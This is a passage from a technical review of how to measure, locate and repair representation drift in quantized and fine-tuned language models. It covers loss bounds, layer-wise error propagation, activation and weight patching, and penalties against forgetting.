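With eight examples, the bound ranks the variants better than the gap does. Suppose a variant's loss rises by an average of 0.05 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. The mean over eight tokens then has a standard error of 0.18, more than three times the rise itself. Squared feature distances are always positive and usually vary less relative to their mean. If they average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, eight tokens give the mean to within about 11%.

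The bound's advantage is narrower for Qwen3-8B-Base. Its correlation is 0.827 with both 8 and 512 examples. The correlation for the measured loss gap starts at 0.755 but reaches 0.878 with 32 examples and 0.928 with 128. An evaluator with 32 examples would rank the Qwen variants better by measuring the loss directly.

With only eight examples, most benchmarks have too few tokens for SVCCA to rank the variants, because its value is 1 for all of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* shows more generally that no measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can meaningfully compare representations with more dimensions than data points.

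CKA has a milder problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA is inflated when coordinates outnumber samples, and that a debiased version removes this dependence. Lin and Sun describe only the standard version, so their small-sample comparison may understate how well CKA can perform.

#### Cost

Teacher forcing in general saves time over generation, and the same pass that gives the bound also gives the loss, CKA and KL divergence. On GSM8K, where a normal test has to generate a worked solution, scoring was about 63 times faster. The difference would have been larger if Lin and Sun had not stopped generation at 1,024 tokens, a limit that 34 of the 256 answers reached. There is no such saving on tests like MMLU, where software usually scores the answer options without generating text.

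Geometric measurements might still be useful if they revealed damage earlier than the loss. Wang tested this with a different set of statistics, which describe how a model's internal vectors spread over their dimensions. In fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B, the combined statistics detected all three kinds of damage tested within 60 training steps. They detected damage before the held-out loss did in only one of nine tests, by 10 steps, but they helped identify the kind of damage. Training repeatedly on eight examples raised the held-out loss by 75% and nearly doubled one measure of spread, whereas too high a learning rate reduced some of the other measures.

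### Where the ranking fails

The bound's worst result is for Qwen3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, where the correlation is −0.02. The average gap there is only 0.0036, and Lin and Sun attribute the failure to noise. The FP4 variant has the largest bound (176) but a gap of 0.0008, while the NF4 variant has a smaller bound (137) and a larger gap (0.0139). The tables also include no 2-bit or 3-bit variants of this model, which removes the easiest comparisons. Their absence can't be the whole explanation, because the same set of variants gives correlations of 0.80 on ARC and 0.85 on SQuAD.

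The correlation for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SQuAD is only 0.52. Noise is a less convincing explanation here, because the average gap is 0.12, among the larger ones. The main cause is the Q2_K variant mentioned earlier, which has the largest bound but the second-smallest gap of the 11 variants.

Two of the ten fine-tuning results for Qwen3-8B-Base, both after BBQ training, also show weak or slightly negative correlations. On TriviaQA there was almost no forgetting to rank, since the gap was only 0.0035 after 300 steps. On MMLU the gap reached about 0.13 by step 75 and then stayed between 0.11 and 0.13. Lin and Sun regard the remaining differences as noise. But if the features kept drifting after step 75, the bound would have kept rising after the loss had stopped getting worse, which would have misled anyone using it as an alarm.

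#### Mixing variants with and without a quantized head

As shown earlier, the head term is zero for GPTQ and BitsAndBytes variants and nearly constant for GGUF variants from Q6_K to Q2_K. In a ranking that mixes these formats, it therefore moves most GGUF variants up by a similar amount.

The effect is strongest for Qwen3-8B-Base on ARC, where the correlation is 0.53. The Q6_K variant has a larger bound than NF4 (115 against 98), although its gap is much smaller (0.0045 against 0.1328). Ranking the tabulated variants by the feature term alone raises the correlation to 0.72. The four variants with the original head are ranked perfectly.

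Lin and Sun say that the GGUF variants, ranked separately, also do clearly better than the mixed group. But the six in their table give only 0.54, mainly because Q3_K_M has the second-largest bound and the second-smallest gap. Separating the two groups is sensible but doesn't fix every ranking. The feature term is the safer score for choosing among variants, though only the full bound limits the loss when the head has changed.

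### When the gap itself misses a change

All these correlations use the gap as the true measure of damage, and sometimes it isn't. The NF4 variant of Llama-3.1-8B has a gap of 0.0000 on SQuAD, smaller than that of the 16-bit copy. But its features have turned by about 13 degrees, and its feature term is 85, compared with 5.6 for the copy. The gap is almost certainly so small because increases and decreases in the loss at individual tokens cancelled out.

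NF4 is the least damaged of the 11 tabulated variants when ranked by the gap, but seventh when ranked by the bound. This disagreement lowers the correlation from 0.95 to 0.77. It counts against the bound even though the bound reflects a real change that the mean loss hides. A better test would compare the bound with the average size of the loss change at each token, or with KL divergence, but Lin and Sun report neither.

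### Comparing different kinds of variant

The feature term can't be used to compare quantized variants with fine-tuned ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on BBQ has a feature term of 0.69 and a gap of 0.061. The 16-bit copy, which was neither trained nor compressed, has a larger feature term, 4.98, but its gap is 0.0001, about 600 times smaller.

The value of 0.69 is probably too small because of the numerical error suspected in the GSM8K results. The SQuAD results, which don't have that problem, lead to the same conclusion. On SQuAD, Llama fine-tuned on TruthfulQA has a feature term of 143 and a gap of 1.34, while the Q2_K variant has a larger feature term (188) but a smaller gap (0.40). The direction of the movement probably explains the difference, as with the TriviaQA results.

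### How widely the results apply

No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of PRISM. All seven models that Lin and Sun tested have about 8 billion parameters, and four are base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. None of the seven is a mixture of experts.

The predicted gap is a difference in cross-entropy on reference answers, which on MMLU means the probability of a single letter. It does not measure long free-form answers or behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Besides the loss of refusals described earlier, Kadadekar found that ordinary quality scores did not reliably indicate truthfulness or bias after quantization.

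## Locating the change inside the backbone

A large feature term shows that the backbone has drifted, but it describes only the backbone's final output vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change could have started in the embedding or in any of the 32 blocks. An obvious next step is to save the running sum after every block in both models and look for the depth at which the difference jumps. The teacher-forced pass that gives the features can also supply these vectors, so the profile requires little more than extra storage. The profile is easy to misread, though, because errors from earlier blocks carry forward and also change what later blocks compute.

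### How errors combine from block to block

Take one token and one block. Let a be the difference between the variant's vector and the base's vector as they enter the block, which is the inherited error. The block adds a correction to the vector in each model, and the difference between the two corrections, b, is the new error. The vectors that leave the block differ by a + b, and expanding the square gives

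‖a + b‖² − ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² + 2 a · b

The squared error therefore changes by the squared length of the new error plus twice its inner product with the inherited error. Suppose the inherited error is (3, 0) and the new error has length 2. If the new error is (0, 2), the squared error rises from 9 to 13. If it is (1.2, 1.6), the squared error rises to 20.2. If it is (−1.2, 1.6), the squared error falls to 5.8, although the block has introduced just as much error as in the other two cases.

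Chen and colleagues measured these quantities in the same NVFP4 variant of Qwen3-32B in which they had found the rotation at the head's input. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 blocks, the inner-product term cancelled 50.2% of the squared new error. The error after block 48 was therefore about 71% of the length that unrelated errors of the same sizes would have produced.

A copy of the model with random weights showed almost no such offset. The inner-product term was at most 0.16% of the squared new error at every block. Rounding changed the weights by about 9.5% in both models, but the final error was 5.5 times as long in the random one, so the size of the rounding errors in the weights is a poor guide to how far the features will move. In saved checkpoints of two other model families, OLMo and Pythia, the offset develops during pretraining.

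The running sum itself also changes in length, so the relative error is often more informative. Let x be the base's vector entering the block, u its correction and x′ = x + u the vector leaving it. With R = ‖a‖/‖x‖ before the block and R′ = ‖a + b‖/‖x′‖ after it,

R′² − R² = (‖u‖²/‖x′‖²)(‖b‖²/‖u‖² − R²) + 2 a · b/‖x′‖² − (2 x · u/‖x′‖²)R²

The first term is positive when the correction is less accurate, relative to its size, than the vector it is added to. The second term is the offset, and the third accounts for growth in the base's vector. Over all 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B, the offset cancelled 63.4% of the first term's total, and the growth term cancelled another 18.4%.

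To test whether the offset limits the error, Chen and colleagues removed it. In blocks 17 to 48, they kept the length of each new error but rotated it to be perpendicular to the inherited error. The final relative error became 2.94 times as large. Reversing the new errors that had opposed the inherited error made the final relative error 8.41 times as large. Both interventions also sharply increased the KL divergence of the output.

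Removing the offset left old errors in place and also raised the first term's total to 4.3 times its earlier value, because later blocks added more error when their inputs were worse. The result was similar in Qwen3-8B, where removing the offset in blocks 6 to 23 multiplied the final squared relative error by 4.8.

### Why a block's own error is not its share of the damage

The new error b mixes a fault in the block with the block's reaction to earlier faults. Let F₀ and F₁ be the corrections that the block computes in the base and the variant, and x₀ and x₁ the inputs it receives in each. Then

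b = [F₁(x₀) − F₀(x₀)] + [F₁(x₁) − F₁(x₀)]

The first bracket changes the weights and keeps the input fixed. The second keeps the variant's weights and changes the input. Chen and colleagues found that the two parts were similar in size in Qwen3-32B, but the second produced 99.9% of the offset. The direct effect of rounding had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. Splitting b in the other order, with the base's block in the middle, gave the same result.

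A block with identical weights in both models can therefore show a large new error. If a LoRA adapter changes only block 10, the first bracket is zero in every later block, but the second usually is not zero. A plot of b, or of the total difference after each block, would make it look as if the whole upper half of the network had changed.

The first bracket is a better measure of a local fault. An evaluator can calculate it by feeding the base's saved input to the variant's block and comparing the result with the base's correction. But it doesn't show how much of the damage the block causes, because later blocks may shrink the error, enlarge it or turn it in a direction that barely affects the head's output. Even in the last block, a smaller error isn't always better. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which reducing the mean squared error of the final block's output could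 make token predictions worse.

The profile also depends on the text. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, the relative error grew faster on GSM8K solutions than on web text. The running sums were shorter on GSM8K, so each correction and its error were larger relative to the sum. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the corrections in blocks 36 to 64 to match the proportions on web text, the final squared relative error fell from 0.121 to 0.062. The error from the same rounded weights can therefore appear to arise at different depths on different reference sets.

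A few tokens can also distort the averages. At about 0.3% of positions, the variant's vector differed in length from the base's by more than half somewhere in the network. Chen and colleagues left these positions out of their main error accounting. Across five models and three kinds of text, the offset cancelled an average of 50.4% of the first term without these positions and 30.4% with them. Plotting the median error at each depth, with the worst tokens shown separately, would help readers distinguish a rare breakdown from general drift.

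### Where fine-tuning changes the activations

Fine-tuning usually changes activations more in layers closer to the output. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared activations before and after training in 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models included several kinds of transformer and two networks with other designs. Billa passed 290 fixed inputs through each model, averaged the activations over each input's tokens, and measured the change at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer.

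The study used two measures, 1 − CKA and the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the best rotation. Billa first shifted and scaled both sets of vectors to the same centre and overall size, so the Procrustes distance lies between 0 and √2. The slope of a straight line fitted through the seven distances is positive if the change increases towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under standard training, and the two measures always agreed on its sign. However, the final layer's share of the total change varied widely. It was 42% in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

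Some of the training set-ups favoured this pattern. One gave different layers different learning rates, and another froze the bottom half of the network. Layers near the output also tend to receive larger updates in general. Billa therefore ran a control on five models that rescaled each layer's update after every step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights. The table gives some of the Procrustes slopes.

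| Model | Training task | Standard training | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Predicting hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | Predicting the next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | Predicting the next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | Predicting the next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Predicting the next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| GPT-2 medium | Matching sentence vectors | 0.849 | −0.006 |
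| Pythia-160m | Matching sentence vectors | 0.418 | −0.106 |

Some slopes became steeper without larger updates near the output, so such updates can't explain the whole pattern. The pattern also depends on how a model is trained, since GPT-2 kept its slope under one kind of training and lost it under another. Among the small models, more of the slope was lost in Pythia and CodeGen, whose attention and feed-forward steps read the same vector instead of working in sequence. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, models of both designs kept a positive slope when trained on next-token prediction.

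A rising profile doesn't show that the last layers changed most, because each layer's vectors contain the changes made in earlier layers. If ten blocks each add an unrelated change of length 1, the total change is 1 after the first block and 3.2 after the tenth. Billa's distances are relative to the size of the activations, so the numbers would differ in practice, but they also include changes from earlier layers.

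#### Old components in new combinations

A sparse autoencoder can show what kind of change has occurred at a given depth. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth, then applied them to the models' chat versions. If fine-tuning had created many new internal components, an autoencoder trained on the base model should have fit the chat model poorly.

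The autoencoders lost only a little accuracy. The share of variation they failed to reproduce rose by about 5% when the base model processed chat data instead of ordinary text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model processed the same data. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better.

Unchanged activations do not fully explain this. At the three depths, a median of 13.0%, 17.1% and 12.7% of tokens had vectors that turned by more than about 26 degrees (a cosine below 0.9). On those tokens, the number of SAE features active in both models was only 10% to 50% of the number active in at least one. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning makes existing SAE features respond in different situations, with little need for new ones. In one chat model, they found that drifted features help produce refusals.

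The overlap figures need a reference point, because any disturbance can switch SAE features on or off. An evaluator could add random noise that rotates the base model's vectors by the same angle as fine-tuning did, then count how many SAE features stay active. If the overlap were similar, the low figure would be weak evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning. The method also describes the change at a given depth but doesn't identify which earlier weights produced it.

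### Reading the training subject from activation differences

The direction of a change can sometimes reveal what a variant was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the base model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences across samples, separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves the shift the texts share.

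They read the averaged difference in three ways. The first applies the final normalization and the head to it, which gives scores for vocabulary tokens. The second, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word and records which words the model then predicts. The third, steering, adds a multiple of the difference to the model's vectors while it generates text.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope returned "cat" and "kitty" among its top tokens, and when steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with text about "cozy cat coffee".

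Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models whose training they knew. They gave the readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

These cases were unusually easy because each model's training examples all shared a narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognizing the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A clear result therefore suggests narrow training, but a variant with a blank result may still have been fine-tuned.

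The method identifies the content of the change better than its location. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest information, but any of the weights before it could have produced the shift seen there.

Another proposal, Zero-Direction Probing, would look for drift in directions that a layer's activations do not use in the base model. It is a theoretical framework with no experiments on real models, so it provides no evidence yet about where quantization or fine-tuning damages a model.

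### Copying activations between the models

None of these profiles shows whether a change at some depth affects the predictions. To find out, an evaluator can undo the change at one place and leave everything else as it is. The first version of the test copies activations:

1. Choose a fixed text and run the base by teacher forcing, saving the output of one component at every position.
2. Run the variant on the same text, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
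3. Let the variant's later parts process the replaced values and record the loss, R_patched.
4. Calculate the recovery, (R₁ − R_patched) / (R₁ − R₀).

If the variant's loss is 0.40 above the base's and falls to 0.30 above it after the replacement, the recovery is 25%. The formula is useless when the base and variant have nearly equal losses, and KL divergence from the base is then a better measure.

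Copying the base's whole running sum into the variant after block k gives the same loss as feeding the output of the base's first k blocks into the variant's remaining ones, because later blocks receive the text only through this sum. Let L_k be that loss. L₀ uses the base's embedding with all of the variant's blocks, and in Llama-3.1-8B L₃₂ uses none of the variant's blocks. The steps L_{k−1} − L_k add up to the loss caused by the blocks, L₀ − L₃₂. The evaluator needs only the base's saved vectors, not a repaired model file. But each step measures the effect of repairing one block when all earlier blocks are already repaired, so a sweep that starts from the last block can attribute different shares of the loss to each block.

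Minder and colleagues used a narrower form of copying to check their averaged difference. They replaced only the part of the variant's vector that lies along that direction:

x̃ = P x₀ + (I − P) x₁

Here P is the projection onto the direction, and I is the identity matrix. In all three models tested, the replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning data, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the replacement lowered the loss of the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests the shift was a form of overfitting. Copying along typical differences between two of the base's own vectors had almost no effect.

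The third model, a small Gemma, was harder to interpret. Its activations had moved so far from the base's that copying base activations along almost any direction did some harm. A base activation may not work with the rest of a heavily changed variant, so poor recovery doesn't always rule out the component as a source of the drift. Tests with equally large but unrelated replacements help show how much harm the copying itself does.

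### Copying weights

A component's activations can differ from the base model's because its own weights changed or because its input did. Suppose rounding damaged only block 5, and block 20 depends heavily on the faulty signal from block 5. Copying block 20's output from the base model could recover much of the lost performance, even though block 20's weights are the same in both models and copying them would change nothing.

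To test the weights, the evaluator copies one component's weights from the base into the variant, runs the variant on the same fixed text without replacing any activations, and calculates the recovery as before. In a quantized variant, this restores one component to full precision, which can be decisive, as it was for the small output layer of the robot-control model described earlier.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed a detailed version of the test for instruction tuning. They copied weights in the opposite direction, from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base, to find which ones could transfer the new ability. Their main experiments used three pairs of models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas.

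A loss on reference answers doesn't suit open-ended instructions well, so Sun and colleagues measured an internal signal. In the tuned model, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the instruction, which gave a direction v at a middle-to-late layer. F is the similarity between a model's activation at that layer and v. For a component c,

recovery(c) = average of [F(base with c copied) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

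If F is 0.1 in the base, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.2 after the copying, the component has recovered 20% of the difference.

Each component was a single attention head or a single neuron in a feed-forward step. For each head, Sun and colleagues copied the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads may share. For each neuron, they copied the two sets of weights that determine its activity and the set that writes its result to the running sum.

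On the task of writing in capitals, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but copying only those heads' weights into the base restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons also damaged performance, and copying their weights restored much more of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry the change made by training, and the middle heads collect and pass on its effects.

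They also traced which neurons supplied the 20 highest-ranked heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap between these neurons and those found by copying weights averaged 35% over the six tasks, and was 54% for the best-matching head. This supports the account, though many of the selected neurons had no match.

#### A faster approximation

Testing every neuron separately is slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. They therefore tried estimating the effect of each replacement from the slope of F:

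change in F ≈ Σ_p (w_tuned,p − w_base,p) × ∂F/∂w_p

The sum covers the weights in one component and uses slopes from the base checkpoint. The calculation took about 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger. Of the top 1,000 neurons, 80% matched those from the full test in the smaller model, but only 49% did in the larger. For the top 20 attention heads, the match was 66% to 68% in all three models. The approximation is good enough to make a shortlist of components, which can then be tested with the full replacement.

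The same formula would work for a quantized variant, with the loss in place of F and the rounding errors in place of the training changes. It relies on the slope staying roughly constant over the whole replacement, which is less likely at 2 bits than at 8.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the recovery scores could help combine models specialized in code, mathematics and following instructions. They gave each model more influence over the components where it had scored highly. Combining the code and instruction models this way gave an IFEval score of 54.0, compared with 40.3 for plain averaging. Their method had the best average over six tests in three of the four combinations. This is indirect evidence that the scores identify weights that matter, at least for following instructions.

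The evidence covers only the six IFEval tasks that yielded a reliable direction. Most of the location tests also measured a single internal direction, so a component that contributes to the task in another way could receive a low score. It is an open question whether early neurons are equally important in a quantized model, because rounding disturbs all the weights of a layer, while instruction tuning changes them to make the model follow instructions.

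### When two layers interact

Suppose only layers A and B have changed, and the variant's loss is 0.40 above the base's. Restoring A recovers 0.30, restoring B recovers 0.25, and restoring both recovers all 0.40. The separate recoveries add up to 0.55, more than the whole gap.

| Layer A | Layer B | Loss above the base |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Variant | 0.40 |
| Base | Variant | 0.10 |
| Variant | Base | 0.15 |
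| Base | Base | 0 |

In the third row, only A is faulty, so A's fault alone causes a loss of 0.15. Likewise, B's fault alone causes a loss of 0.10. These add up to 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 arises only when both faults are present. Restoring either layer removes this shared loss, so adding the two recoveries counts it twice and gives a total that is 0.15 too high.

Each layer's share therefore depends on the order of repair. Repairing A first recovers 0.30, and B then adds 0.10. Repairing B first recovers 0.25, and A then adds 0.15. Averaging over the two orders gives the layers' Shapley values, 0.225 for A and 0.175 for B. These add up to 0.40, which is convenient for a report, but no actual repair would recover either amount.

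The opposite pattern is easier to miss. If either fault alone is enough to spoil the prediction, restoring A or B alone might recover only 0.05, while restoring both would recover 0.40. Someone testing one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Sun and colleagues saw something similar among the early neurons, where no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but disabling a fairly small group made performance collapse.

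Restoring one layer can make a variant worse. Some quantization methods adjust later layers to compensate for errors in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, Quantization Error Propagation. Restoring an early layer of a variant made this way would remove the error but leave the compensation in place, so the loss could rise even though the restored weights are more accurate.

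Testing all pairs would reveal many of these cases, but a model with 32 blocks has 496 pairs. Starting with groups, such as the first, middle and last thirds of the network, and dividing only those that recover a substantial part of the loss requires fewer tests. For each remaining group, the evaluator can measure how much of the loss restoring it recovers in the variant and how much loss adding its fault causes in the base. If the two numbers differ noticeably, the group interacts with something else.

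### Ruling out a suspected component

Comparing weights can't establish the cause of a change, but it can sometimes rule out a possible cause. Santillana (2026) did this in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* while investigating two small Spanish-language security models that should have been able to call external tools. A tool call is a short block of structured text that begins with a special token. The models, with about 660 million and 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.660 and 0.650 on a keyword test of tool use.

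Santillana replaced the keyword test with a "diagnostic ladder", a series of checks that take little compute. The first check gave the models real examples from their training data and required a well-formed tool call. The smaller model succeeded six times out of six, and the larger model never did. The keyword test had hidden this complete failure by giving the larger model credit for mentioning tools in ordinary prose.

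The next check measured the probability of the special token at the point where a call should begin. In the larger model, it was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the failure occurred before the model began writing the call. The exact position matters because the smaller model had learned to write a line break first, so measuring one token too early gave a probability near zero even though the call followed almost every time.

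Saved checkpoints also showed when the larger model lost the habit. The average probability was 0.43 early in a training phase dominated by web text, and it fell below one in a million within 12,000 steps. The few calls the model made at the earlier point were exact copies of training examples, so it lost a memorized response rather than a general skill.

Another 2,202 training steps repaired the larger model. It then produced a well-formed call on 95.9% of 269 training examples, up from 10.0%. Nearly all of these calls copied the training answers, so the ladder also includes a test on new prompts. In that test, the repaired model gave the right call on 53.6% of the 166 requests that needed one, compared with 42.8% for the smaller model.

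#### The embedding that did not move

The special token's embedding was a plausible location for the change, because web text would have given it little useful training. The last check compared the repaired model with its direct parent, the checkpoint from which the repair started. The special token's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.999996 with its earlier value, and 97.7% of the numbers in the whole embedding table were bit-identical. Because the model has tied embeddings, this result ruled out the token's output weights as well as its embedding.

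The embedding table had hardly changed because of its number format. Near a typical weight of 0.036, the 16-bit format can represent only values about 0.00012 apart, and any change smaller than half that is lost to rounding. Each training step changed a weight by roughly 0.00001 at most, so the embeddings were almost frozen even though the repair was supposed to train them.

Attention weights had moved more. About 6% of the query and key weights had changed in two late layers, and up to 15% of some attention weights had changed in the first layer. Even there, the cosines stayed above 0.9997. So a large change in behaviour can come from weight changes that look negligible.

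The choice of statistic also affected which part appeared to have changed most. The largest change to any single number was 0.0060 in the embedding table and 0.0043 in the query weights of one late layer. Ranking the two parts by this measure would have wrongly put the embedding table first, because a few extreme entries determine the maximum. The cosine and the fraction of changed entries ranked them correctly.

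The choice of parent checkpoint also mattered. Santillana first compared the repaired model with another checkpoint from the same family and got "uniformly saturated cosines". With every value at its limit, the comparison couldn't show which parts training had changed. Santillana discarded it after finding the true parent's name in the training script.

A comparison can still be useful when the base checkpoint isn't the modified model's direct parent. Minder and colleagues compared some fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models instead of the chat models they came from, and the agent still identified the subject of the narrow training. A strong shared shift can remain detectable despite the added differences from chat training. Finding which weights a short repair changed takes more precision, and the other differences between the checkpoints can easily be larger than the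 changes made by the repair.

The comparison with the true parent ruled out the embedding as the place where the repair worked, but it didn't prove that the attention weights were responsible. A direct test would be to copy those weights from the repaired model into its parent and check whether the tool calls come back.

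## Using a diagnosis to choose a repair

A poor score is enough to show that a variant needs repair. A diagnosis is worth the extra work only if it leads to a better repair than someone would have tried without it. Lin and Sun proposed a repair for each part of their bound but tested only one.

| What has changed | Proposed repair | Tested by Lin and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Per-channel scaling, or higher precision for outlier channels | No |
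| Head | More bits for the head, or no quantization | No |
| Shape, after quantization | More bits for the layers that cause the change | No |
| Shape, during fine-tuning | A training penalty on the change | Yes |

Per-channel scaling helps when software rounds activations as well as weights. Safronov used a form of it called SmoothQuant on the head of Gemma-3-1B. For each input channel j, the method calculates

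δ_j = √(max |x_j| / max |w_j|)

where x_j stands for the channel's activations and w_j for the weights that multiply them. It then divides the activations by δ_j and multiplies the weights by it, which leaves the scores unchanged before rounding. Suppose activations reach 100 in one channel and 1 in another, with weights of up to 0.04 in both. After scaling, the activations reach 2 and 0.2, so the outlier is 10 times as large as the ordinary channel instead of 100 times, and a shared rounding step suits both better. Without the scaling, the 8-bit head produced unusable text.

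This repair clearly works, but ρ might not have identified it, because ρ misses outliers that are the same size in the base and the variant.

The repair paired with the head can also be a poor choice. The 6-bit head in the Q6_K variant of Qwen3-8B-Base dominates the bound on SQuAD, but as shown earlier, it probably does little harm. Restoring it to 16 bits would add about three quarters of a gigabyte and recover very little. A 4-bit head can do real damage, but a correction like ARCHead's removes most of it without the extra bits.

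### A training penalty on changes in shape

Standard LoRA leaves the head frozen, so only the backbone can cause forgetting, meaning a loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Lin and Sun therefore add the change in shape to the training loss:

L_total = L_task + λ [1 − Ω(Z₀, Z_t)]

L_task is the usual cross-entropy on the fine-tuning data. Z₀ holds the base model's features on a small reference set, and Z_t holds the current model's features on the same text. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the value used for the main results, an Ω of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss.

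The reference set has 32 sequences from a held-out part of the fine-tuning task and does not overlap with the training examples or the benchmarks. The base model's features only have to be computed once, but the current model's features have to be recomputed at every training step.

After 300 training steps on TruthfulQA, the risk gap of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.843 over the five other benchmarks without a penalty and 0.681 with one. The penalty also raised mean Ω from 0.906 to 0.931. More than 90% of the improvement came from SQuAD and TriviaQA, where forgetting was worst. Even with the penalty, the gap on TriviaQA was 2.12, enough to change perplexity by a factor of about 8.

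Lin and Sun also tried replay, which adds the ordinary training loss on the reference sequences. It lowered the mean gap to 0.764 and did slightly better than the penalty on ARC and MMLU. Replay normally uses old material, but these sequences come from the new task. Using the same text for both methods makes the comparison fair in one sense, though it also removes replay's usual advantage.

### Forgetting less by learning less

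A method that barely changes the model causes little forgetting, but the model also learns little. Lin and Sun therefore report the fine-tuning loss alongside the forgetting, and they chose each method's settings to bring its fine-tuning loss as close as possible to the loss reached with the penalty.

Two of the methods penalize changes to the weights. L2-SP uses the squared distance of each weight from its starting value. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) does the same, but gives a larger penalty to weights whose squared loss gradients suggest they are important. Layer freezing trains LoRA adapters only in the layers nearest the output, here the top 16 of 32. The table gives means over three training runs with different random seeds.

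| Method | Mean forgetting | Loss on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Shape penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Layer freezing | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The shape penalty beat replay and both weight penalties on both measures. The choice of reference text mattered little. Forgetting averaged 0.690 across four different draws of only eight sequences.

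Layer freezing caused far less forgetting than any other method. Lin and Sun discount this because the frozen model learned the task less well than the one with the shape penalty. But compared with ordinary training, freezing half the layers halved forgetting and also lowered task loss. They tried adapters in the top 4, 8 and 16 layers. Adapters in the top 20 or 24 might have matched the shape penalty's task loss, but their effect on forgetting is unknown. Layer freezing, a simple method that needs no measurement of shape, may therefore be as good as the shape penalty.

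EWC may also have been at a disadvantage because its importance estimates came from the 32 TruthfulQA sequences and may not reflect which weights matter for trivia or reading comprehension.

### Where restoring the shape did not help

In Lin and Sun's results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on BBQ, preventing a fall in Ω did not reduce forgetting on three of five benchmarks. It should have reduced forgetting if the fall were the cause.

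| Reference set | Ω, no penalty | Ω, penalty | Risk gap, no penalty | Risk gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| MMLU | 0.874 | 0.976 | 0.353 | 0.500 |
| SQuAD | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| TriviaQA | 0.978 | 0.996 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| GSM8K | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.013 |

On MMLU, the penalty reduced feature drift as intended. It removed about four fifths of the drift in shape and cut the whole feature term from 180 to 80, so a hidden change in scale can't explain the result. Forgetting on MMLU still rose by 41%. Mean forgetting over the five benchmarks rose from 0.179 to 0.195, though replay did worse, at 0.241.

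Lin and Sun argue that the drift on ARC and MMLU had not turned into forgetting, so the penalty had little to remove. This explanation is plausible for ARC but less convincing for MMLU, which had the largest gap of the five before the penalty, and it doesn't explain why forgetting increased. They report no repeat runs for BBQ, so chance may account for some of the differences.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, the penalty had almost no effect. Without it, mean Ω was already 0.991 after training on TruthfulQA and 0.999 after BBQ. Lin and Sun conclude that there was no drift in shape to repair. But forgetting still occurred. After TruthfulQA training, the gap on SQuAD was 0.876 without the penalty, at an Ω of 0.993, and 0.903 with it.

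So forgetting can be severe when Ω has hardly fallen, and it can get worse when Ω recovers. Ω does not show whether the features have moved in a harmful direction. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that low overall drift does not imply better retention in models trained on one task after another.

In the earlier "Paris" example, the base's features are (1.5, 0.5) and the loss is 0.170. Two possible movements have opposite effects:

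| New features | Ω | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0.1) | 0.964 | 0.146 |
| (1.2, 0.2) | 0.988 | 0.291 |

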